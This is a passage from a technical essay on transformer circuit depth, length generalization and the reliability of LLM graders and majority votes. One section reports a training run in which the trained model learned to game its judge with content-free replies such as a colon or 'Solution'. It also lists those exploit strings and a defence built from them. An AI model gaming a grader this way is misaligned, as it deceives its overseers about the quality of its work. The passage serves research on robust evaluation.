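*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" more broadly, for any network that simulates n steps of a finite-state machine with far fewer than n layers, even if its output is always correct. The pairing method is a shortcut in this sense, and it needs only about log n layers to simulate n steps of any finite-state machine.

Whether a machine needs only a constant number of layers depends on the algebra of its moves. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite-state machine breaks down into a chain of simple parts. Some parts are memory cells, which a new symbol overwrites, and the others are sets of reversible moves that don't break down any further. If all the reversible parts are counters that cycle, such as "even, odd, even", one layer can simulate each part in the chain, and the chain's length doesn't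 depend on the input. The 24 rearrangements of four objects break down into three counters with two states and one with three. The rearrangements of five objects contain a part with 60 moves that is not a counter, so this method fails for them.

The construction for parity takes one layer. Suppose the network has to handle strings of up to eight bits. At each position, the attention head gives every bit so far a weight of 1/16 and puts the remaining weight on a blank token at the start, so on 1011 it returns 3/16. The feedforward layer has four neurons for each possible count from 0 to 8, and each group of four responds only to values very close to its count divided by 16. The group for 3/16 outputs 1, for "odd". On a string of nine ones, the head returns 9/16. No group responds to that value, so the network wrongly outputs 0, for "even".

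Liu and colleagues then tested whether training finds shortcuts. They trained networks similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, to predict a machine's state after every step of random inputs of length 100. On all 19 machines, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right once the network had enough layers. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, for four of the machines.

| Task | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 13 layers |
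|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity | 99.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| four objects, all 24 rearrangements | 17.6 | 27.1 | 72.5 | 99.9 |
| five objects, 60 rearrangements | 23.1 | 46.7 | 100 | 100 |
| five objects, all 120 rearrangements | 11.8 | 19.7 | 51.8 | 99.3 |

As in the experiments by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, the number of layers needed doesn't follow the boundary between TC0 and NC1. Models needed 13 layers to pass 99% accuracy when tracking four objects, as many as for the full five-object task and more than for its restricted version. Liu and colleagues suggest that tasks with more states may be easier to learn because each label carries more information. Training was unstable, and with two layers the median run on parity reached only 83% accuracy.

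These accuracies are for test inputs drawn in the same way as the training inputs. In another experiment, the networks learned parity on strings of 40 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their accuracy fell when the researchers changed the proportion of ones but kept the length at 40, and it was worse on counts of ones that had been rare in training. We would expect this from a network that counts the ones and looks up the answer. Only about one in 11 million of these random strings has 36 or more ones, so a network trained on a few million strings has probably never seen such a count.

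Longer strings cause the same problem, since 128 random bits contain 64 ones on average, more than any 40-bit string can contain. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond length 40, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, stayed perfect up to 128. Shifting the position numbers at random during training improved the transformers' accuracy but did not make it perfect.

Liu and colleagues fixed the failure by having the network write down the state after every bit and biasing its attention towards recent tokens. Without this bias, writing the states didn't help on longer strings, because a network can still count instead of using the states it has written. The fix is slower than the shortcut because the network needs a pass for every bit.

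### Judging entailment by the number of rules

A learned rule can also fail on inputs no longer than those in training. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) gave a network some facts, some rules and a query, and asked whether the query follows from the facts and rules. For example, "Alice is kind", "if kind, then calm" and "if kind and calm, then famous" together imply that Alice is famous, in two steps. The problems used a fixed format, with up to 30 adjectives and 120 rules, and took at most six steps.

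Zhang and colleagues used the 12-layer version of BERT, an older transformer, and first set its weights by hand. One layer reads the text, and each later layer applies all the rules once to the facts established so far. This network solved every problem of up to ten steps, so BERT has enough depth for the task.

They then trained BERT on examples sampled in two ways. In the rules-first method, they chose facts and rules at random and worked out which statements followed. In the labels-first method, they decided at random which statements should be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce every problem in the set, but with different probabilities, so a network that had learned to apply the rules should do well on both. The table gives percentage accuracy by the number of steps a problem needs.

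| Training examples | Test examples | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rules-first | rules-first | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| rules-first | labels-first | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| labels-first | labels-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| labels-first | rules-first | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on both kinds of example did not solve the problem. The network reached 95.6% on new six-step problems from the mixture, but only 55.2% after a slight change to the labels-first method.

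The number of rules partly predicted whether a query followed, because adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer. In the rules-first examples, 92.7% of queries followed when there were 80 rules, compared with about half when there were 38. When the researchers rebalanced the training set so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules, accuracy on six-step labels-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

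Other cues remained, such as the number of facts and the average rule length, and they are stronger in combination. The query followed from the facts and rules in about 91% of rules-first examples with 15 facts, and in 99% of those that also had exactly 58 rules and a certain average rule length. Balancing that one combination would require generating more than 55 times as many examples as the training set needs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues together is infeasible. Better data collection wouldn't eliminate the cues, because they result from the logic of the task.

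### Which checks carry over to longer inputs

Some learned checks keep working beyond the training lengths, and there are several theories about which ones do. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. RASP-L is a version of RASP in which programs can compare position numbers and move to the next or previous position, but can't do other arithmetic on positions. The researchers excluded operations such as halving a position number because position vectors that support them up to length 20 may not support them at length 50.

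"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program exists for the task, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs.

The conjecture fitted all seven tasks the researchers tested. Counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a list without repeats all have short programs, and networks trained on these tasks also handled longer inputs. Networks trained to count over up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect at 100. The researchers found no short program for parity, addition, or copying a list with repeats. For parity and addition, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

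Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to change how well networks handle longer inputs. For parity, they labelled each bit with a letter and had the network write the letter of every 1, followed by the parity so far. If the input is 00110, with bits labelled a to e, the network writes "even, c, odd, d, even". Each token then needs only a short program, and most networks trained on strings of more than 35 bits were perfect at 50 bits. For finding the most frequent symbol, the researchers designed steps that look natural to a person but need a longer program, and these steps lowered accuracy on longer inputs.

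*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large network with random initial weights mixes many computations. Showing that no short program exists is also hard, because Zhou and colleagues did not fully formalize RASP-L.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced it with the counting language C-RASP, for which such proofs are possible. They also allowed programs to use nearby symbols and repeating patterns of positions, such as every second one. They proved that an idealized learner eventually generalizes on any check that such a program can express. For each n, the learner sees the right answers for all inputs up to length n/2. Among the transformers that fit those answers, it picks one that is close to the simplest, with a penalty on layers,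 precision, large weights and attention between distant positions.

The proof works by elimination. If a program for the check exists, the penalty stays below a fixed limit for every n, and only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to meet that limit. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose a mistake in each one, only algorithms that are correct at every length remain.

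The experiments used ordinary training instead, on inputs up to length 50. Among 17 regular languages, Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 but not on the four. One of the four was a very simple memory check. The symbols are a, b and e, where e means "no change", and the network must say whether the last symbol other than e was b. Results on eight algorithmic tasks, including copying and addition, also matched the prediction. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same pattern with training up to length 200 and tests up to 500.

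*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that all the tasks in an earlier set of such tests are in TC0, although success on longer inputs varied widely among them. C-RASP is therefore a much better predictor of these trained networks' behavior than the circuit bound is. It also predicts that a one-pass grader trained on short lists of permutations will fail on longer lists, because C-RASP can't express the check the grader has to perform.

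This prediction of failure rests mostly on experiments. The theorem guarantees success for checks that C-RASP can express, but it doesn't rule out success for other checks when the test inputs are only twice as long as the training inputs. The idealized learner also has access to every short input and finds nearly the best weights, which real training does not do. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, whose guarantee depends on a similar learner.

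### Sensitive checks and fragile weights

C-RASP doesn't explain why training misses weights that would work for parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces this failure to sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped individually. For 1,000 random bits, the average sensitivity is 1,000 for parity, about 25 for majority, and 1 for checking whether the first bit is a 1. Permutation tracking is as sensitive as parity, since replacing any one instruction with a different one always changes the final order.

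If a head averages 1,000 bits equally, flipping one of them changes the result by only 0.001. To compute parity, the network has to turn this small difference into the opposite answer. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalization, which magnifies a vector when its entries are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin proved that the weights or the magnification must grow with the input length. Strong magnification makes the network fragile, and they showed that even a tiny random change to the weights will, on average, make it fail at parity on long enough inputs.

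Training on short strings may bring a network's weights close to ones that compute parity at every length, but the network may still fail on long strings. In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, noise in the weights disrupted the computation of parity more as the strings got longer. For majority and the first-bit check, the disruption was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew with length. When the network wrote the running parity after each bit, the disruption stayed low even at around 300 bits, because each new token depends on only one bit and the previous result.

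The theorem is about very long inputs and about networks in which every position attends to every other, unlike most language models. It describes which weights are fragile but not how the weights change during training. C-RASP predicts the failure on the memory check, but sensitivity doesn't explain it, because the answer usually depends on only the last few symbols.

### How long the training inputs must be

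Huang and colleagues proved that some training length is enough, but their theorem doesn't give that length, which a developer would want to know. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that adding parameters or examples often makes little difference, so the scaling laws that predict a model's average error don't give this length either. One approach, taken in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), is to bound how much a network's output can differ between two strings that have different lengths but similar averages.

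*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reports that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program. For a version with limited precision, a length exponential in the size of the program is sufficient, and this bound is tight. The paper reduces the bound to a polynomial by measuring strings in compressed form, so that a thousand repetitions of ab count as a short string.

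*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on every string up to a certain length agree on all strings. The proof combines the two networks into one machine that never returns to a state it has left and enters a special state when the networks first disagree. If a string leads to a disagreement, deleting every symbol that left the state unchanged gives a string that still leads to it. The length of this string is at most the number of state changes, which has a fixed limit. The result is exact, but a trainer can't test every string of even 100 bits, so the paper also derives bounds for random samples.

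### Graders that accept a colon

Widely used language models also accept answers on superficial cues when they act as graders. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run went wrong. They were training a model to answer questions and rewarded it whenever a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, classified its response as matching a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only an opening such as "Solution", but the judge kept accepting them.

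The researchers then tested ten responses with no content on five sets of questions, three of them mathematical. The responses included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of them answers a question, so every acceptance is an error. The table gives the percentage accepted, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

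| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |

These models are all old, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. But the errors clearly don't come from a lack of depth, because seeing that a colon doesn't contain the reference answer takes almost no computation, and an AC0 circuit could do it.

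Reasoning before the verdict was not a reliable defence. When the judges wrote out their reasoning and took a majority vote over five attempts, the average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better on mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem itself and comparing its solution with the reference. On a set of general reasoning questions, where judges often need to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

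Three of the judges in the table, General-Verifier, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B, were trained specifically as graders. Multi-sub RM is Qwen2.5-7B after training on 160,000 graded responses. To make Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples labeled "no" in which the response was only the first sentence of a solution, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode". None of these sentences was among the ten test responses. Most of the improvement over the original Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary graded examples, which lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, but the added examples cut the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%.

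The extra training didn't make the grader reject too much. Its agreement with human judgements was about the same as Multi-sub RM's, and its accuracy on the harder of two grading benchmarks was 84.4%, against 82.5%. However, a model in training gets rewarded for finding any cue that still works. Zhao and colleagues trained against empty openings but left phrases near the end of a solution, such as those that announce a check of the result, for later work.

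## How far the theory predicts the reliability of real graders

The circuit model can't explain why a grader accepts a colon as an answer, and it is unclear how many of a real grader's other errors it can explain. The model describes how a fixed design behaves as inputs grow without limit, but real graders only receive inputs of limited length.

### One network and a limited context

A deployed grader has a fixed size and a limited context window, so it can receive only finitely many different inputs. Some circuit of depth 3 grades all of them correctly, because it can contain a table of the answers. But a table for 1,000-bit inputs may need 2^1,000 gates, so the useful question is whether a circuit of realistic size and the grader's depth can grade them all correctly.

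In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 80 layers are enough to track permutations through lists of more than 200,000 instructions. A one-pass grader could therefore do this check reliably on every list it is likely to receive, even if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

The objection is much weaker for predicting a program's output. A program of a few lines can run for a million steps, so a short context doesn't limit the serial work required. Without a general shortcut, 80 layers are far too few to do that work.

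Models also get deeper over time. The reader who raised this with Fortnow in the comments on Computational Complexity thought that the number of layers had grown roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. How much the extra layers help depends on the check. If the check works by combining items in pairs, and each round of pairing takes four layers, going from 80 layers to 160 adds 20 rounds, so the model can handle a list about a million times longer. If each step has to wait for the one before, doubling the layers only doubles the number of steps the model can do.

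Constants can also make an asymptotic result irrelevant in practice. For example, Szeider calculated that the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis does exhaustive search on any input that a computer could store.

### Typical and adversarial inputs

A proof that a problem lies outside TC0 would show only that every TC0 circuit family fails on some inputs. Typical inputs may be much easier. Suppose a graph has 1,000 points and each pair is linked independently with probability one half. The chance that two given points have no neighbour in common is about (3/4)^998, or less than one in 10^120. A grader that accepts every claim that two points are connected would almost never be wrong on such graphs, even though connectivity is complete for L.

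He and colleagues therefore distinguish three degrees of difficulty. A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit family solves every input. It is average-case serial if every shallow circuit family fails on at least some fixed fraction of long inputs, and maximally serial if none does noticeably better than guessing. On a task that is only inherently serial, a model that writes nothing before answering could still be right almost all the time.

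If permutation tracking is hard at all, it is also hard on typical inputs. A shallow circuit that got two thirds of random lists right could be turned into a slightly deeper one that is reliable on every list, using the disguises that a grader can use when questioning a stronger model. He and colleagues use a stronger 2013 result by Miles and Viola. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the version with 60 rearrangements is maximally serial.

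The answers a grader receives may not be typical. If a grader accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a model that tries a million different bad answers will find about 100 that pass. Training that rewards acceptance then makes those answers more common, so a grader's error rate can be much higher on work optimized against it than on ordinary work.

### Two ways for accuracy to fall with length

The theory predicts that a one-pass network will do well on a serial check up to some length and then fall to guessing, and that adding layers will increase that length. The small networks trained by He and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal behaved this way. He and colleagues also gave the 60-rearrangement problem in words to open-weight reasoning models. Without chains of thought, these models fell to the guessing rate, and a chain of limited length helped less as the lists grew.

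*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) compares how well an ordinary transformer and a recurrent looped one track the order of five objects through a list of swaps. After 256 swaps, the looped network gave the correct final order 97.3% of the time and the ordinary transformer 0.85%, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible orders. At 512 swaps, the looped network's accuracy fell to 55.7% and varied widely. The ordinary transformer got 9.3% of the intermediate orders right over those 512 swaps, about what it would score by tracking the first 44 swaps perfectly and guessing the rest.

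Tests on larger language models often find a smoother decline. *seqBench* (2025) fits the success rate on problems with L steps to the curve

P(L) = e^(−L/L₀)

where L₀ is different for each model. It was 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B, so the first model's success rate halves every 59 steps and the second's roughly every step. *seqBench* interprets the decline as a bottleneck in the transformer architecture. But a constant chance of error at each step, about 1.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives the same curve whatever the depth of the network.

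*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) found a similar decline in five models on problems of 5 to 50 steps. Forcing the models to write out the state in detail did not help, which suggests that a lack of depth did not cause the decline.

Accuracy can fall with length even when a task needs no serial work. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports such a fall for reversing a list, where each output item is a copy of one input item. One formula fitted the errors on both this task and a long chain of multiplications and additions. Earlier researchers had attributed errors on tasks like the second to the limited expressive power of transformers. Because current models write out their reasoning, the paper instead suggests that small errors in attention accumulate.

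A decline in accuracy with length is therefore weak evidence for a depth limit. The evidence is much stronger if accuracy falls to chance at a length that depends on the number of layers, and recovers when the network can write down or carry forward its intermediate results.

### What current models do in one pass

Ryan Greenblatt measured how well large models answer when they can't write anything first. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition mathematics problems this way, and 51% with filler tokens.

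*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) also expresses such results as a time horizon, which is how long people need for the problems that a model gets right half the time. The human times were Opus 4.5's own estimates for a median participant in AIME, a mathematics competition. A time horizon is also a poor measure of serial depth, because a person adds up a column of numbers one entry at a time, while a network can add them all at once.

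His tests on chains of facts measure serial depth more directly. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can look up element 86, radon. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* gives these percentages of right answers, with filler tokens for the first two models:

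| Model | Two facts in a chain | Three facts in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

Every model was at or near chance on chains of four. Models did better when they could recall the facts in parallel. When the question asked for the sum of two facts, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When it asked for the element whose atomic number was that sum, accuracy fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. The two sets of questions drew on slightly different facts, but the extra lookup probably accounts for most of the drop.

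Recalling the facts is also part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three lookups perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time.

Smaller models fail to find a fact indirectly even when recall is not a problem. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model could repeat a birth year stated directly in the prompt at least 99.1% of the time. When the model had to find the year through an intermediate person, only transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% accuracy, and most models stayed near chance.

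Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested longer chains. Each of their graphs has several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. The model reads the links, the centre and the end point of one branch, and must immediately name the first point on that branch. Since all the branches look alike near the centre, the model has to follow the links.

A small eight-layer transformer learned to do this for three steps, and adding layers didn't help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off and examples in the prompt, reached seven. These figures are generous, because a model counted as reaching a given number of steps if its accuracy there was detectably above guessing.

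The networks could have followed more steps than they learned to. Language models trained on five-step problems also handled problems of up to eight steps, while models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. In earlier work, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems handled at least 15 steps in one pass. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the path, the models learned to follow 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

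The single-pass limits in these experiments are therefore well below what the number of layers allows. The doubling method for graph connectivity needs only three rounds for a chain of eight links, but models don't seem to learn it when trained on final answers alone. A single-pass grader may miss an error only a few unstated steps from the text, even though a network of its size could find it with better weights. All of these models are at least several months old, and in Greenblatt's tests the best recent model did far better than GPT-4, so the best current models can probably follow longer chains.

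### Benchmarks of graders

Graders face several difficulties at once, and benchmarks show which matter most. ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem. Most of its problems have a single final answer, which can help a grader that has seen the problem before.

*Hard2Verify* uses recent olympiad problems, and more than three quarters of its items require a proof or another open-ended response. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, divided into 1,860 steps. Experts marked each step as right or wrong, counting it as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or wasn't properly justified.

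Each score below is the harmonic mean of the percentage of right items that a grader accepts and the percentage of wrong items that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50, and accepting everything scores 0.

| Grader | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
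| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

These scores date from October 2025, and newer models would presumably do better, but the difference between the two benchmarks is still informative. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0. Their scores on *Hard2Verify* are so low because weak graders accept almost every step.

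Part of this weakness seems to come from a lack of serial computation. Raising reasoning effort from low to high improved gpt-oss-120B's score on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6, and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model that scores steps without writing any reasoning, did better than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model of the same size that could write before judging. Here, training on scoring steps apparently mattered more than the opportunity to reason.

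Other grading errors involve the standard of proof. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it at only one point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and omitted one. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps. Finding the missing case may take some computation, but a grader must first treat an unproved statement as an error, and circuit depth does not affect whether it does.

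Vague criteria can also limit graders that judge whole answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average on 400 pairs from RewardBench, compared with 66% for five small open-weight models. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of judgements about safety, the averages were 71% and 65%. The gap was much smaller there, probably because the stronger models and the people who labelled the pairs had different ideas of which response was better, a disagreement that more layers would not settle.

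*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a clearer case of shared errors. Nine models had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the label chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. In about half of these shared errors, the models wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. The models seem to have used the word more broadly than people do.

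Missing knowledge also leads models to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A grader with the same misconception would accept that option no matter how many layers it had.

### A vote is one more gate

A common way to get more reliable verdicts from unreliable graders is to take a majority vote. In the circuit model, the vote is a single threshold gate that takes all the verdicts as input. If each grader is a circuit of depth 1,163, as in the earlier example of a 40-layer network, the combined circuit has depth 1,164.

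He and colleagues prove more generally that running a transformer a constant number of times still amounts to a shallow circuit, even if later passes read the outputs of earlier ones. So if no shallow circuit can do better than guessing on long random lists of permutations, neither can a vote among a fixed number of one-pass graders.

Voting can still make graders more reliable on checks within their reach. If nine graders are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. Shared errors reduce this benefit. For N graders that are each right with probability p, and whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the fraction that are right as

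p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If ρ = 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, but if ρ > 0, it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. By this measure, N correlated graders provide as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ > 0, this is never more than 1/ρ independent graders, however large N is.

The correlation among Kohli's nine judges was 0.391, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The table compares the vote with the best single model on Kohli's three datasets and on the questions about Colombian law, which 15 models answered.

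| Test | Best single model (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| Colombian law | 90.5 | 84.3 |

On the law questions, at least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but the vote had no way of knowing which.

Better graders don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench, which makes the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas a majority vote of three independent judges, each 92% accurate, would be right 98.2% of the time.

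Using models from different companies made little difference. The correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three best models alone.

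### Weighting the votes

Giving better graders more weight can help when their accuracies differ. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 reward models and language-model judges to choose among many answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written to the same problem. Weights learned from plenty of labelled answers made the chosen answer right up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average did.

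Labels are expensive, so their method, Weaver, estimates each grader's accuracy mainly from how often the graders agree. A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose that graders A, B and C make independent errors, that each is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and that each does better than chance. Let a be twice A's accuracy minus 1, and define b and c similarly. If A and B agree at rate p, then 2p − 1 = ab, and the same holds for the other pairs. If A agrees with each of B and C 66% of the time, and B and C agree 58% of the time, then ab = ac = 0.32 and bc = 0.16. So a² = (ab)(ac)/(bc) = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, which gives a = 0.8 and an accuracy of 90% for A. The same calculation gives 70% for B and C.

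If half of all answers are right and A accepts an answer that B and C reject, the answer is right with probability 62%. A majority vote would reject it, but a weighted vote, which gives better graders larger weights, would accept it. The weighted vote is still a single threshold gate.

The method works only if errors are independent. If B and C were copies of each other, they would always agree, so the same calculation would give both an accuracy of 100% and lower the estimate for A from 90% to 66%.

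Kohli's results look less favourable to weighting. Established methods, including accuracy-weighted voting, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and what independent judges would achieve, even when they could use the right answers to set the weights. This is probably because Kohli's judges were more alike in accuracy than Weaver's verifiers. The judges' error rates all lay between 28% and 36%, so there was little to gain from preferring one to another, while the verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points.

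Weaver chose the right answer 87.7% of the time on average, about the same as the reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 86.7%. Llama had written out each solution before the graders saw it, and they only had to pick a good one, so the result doesn't show that a vote can replace serial reasoning.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single network of 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's scores. It reads a problem and an answer together and scores the answer in one pass. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy while using up to 99.97% less computation for verification, so on these tasks one shallow network could replace the vote with little loss of accuracy.
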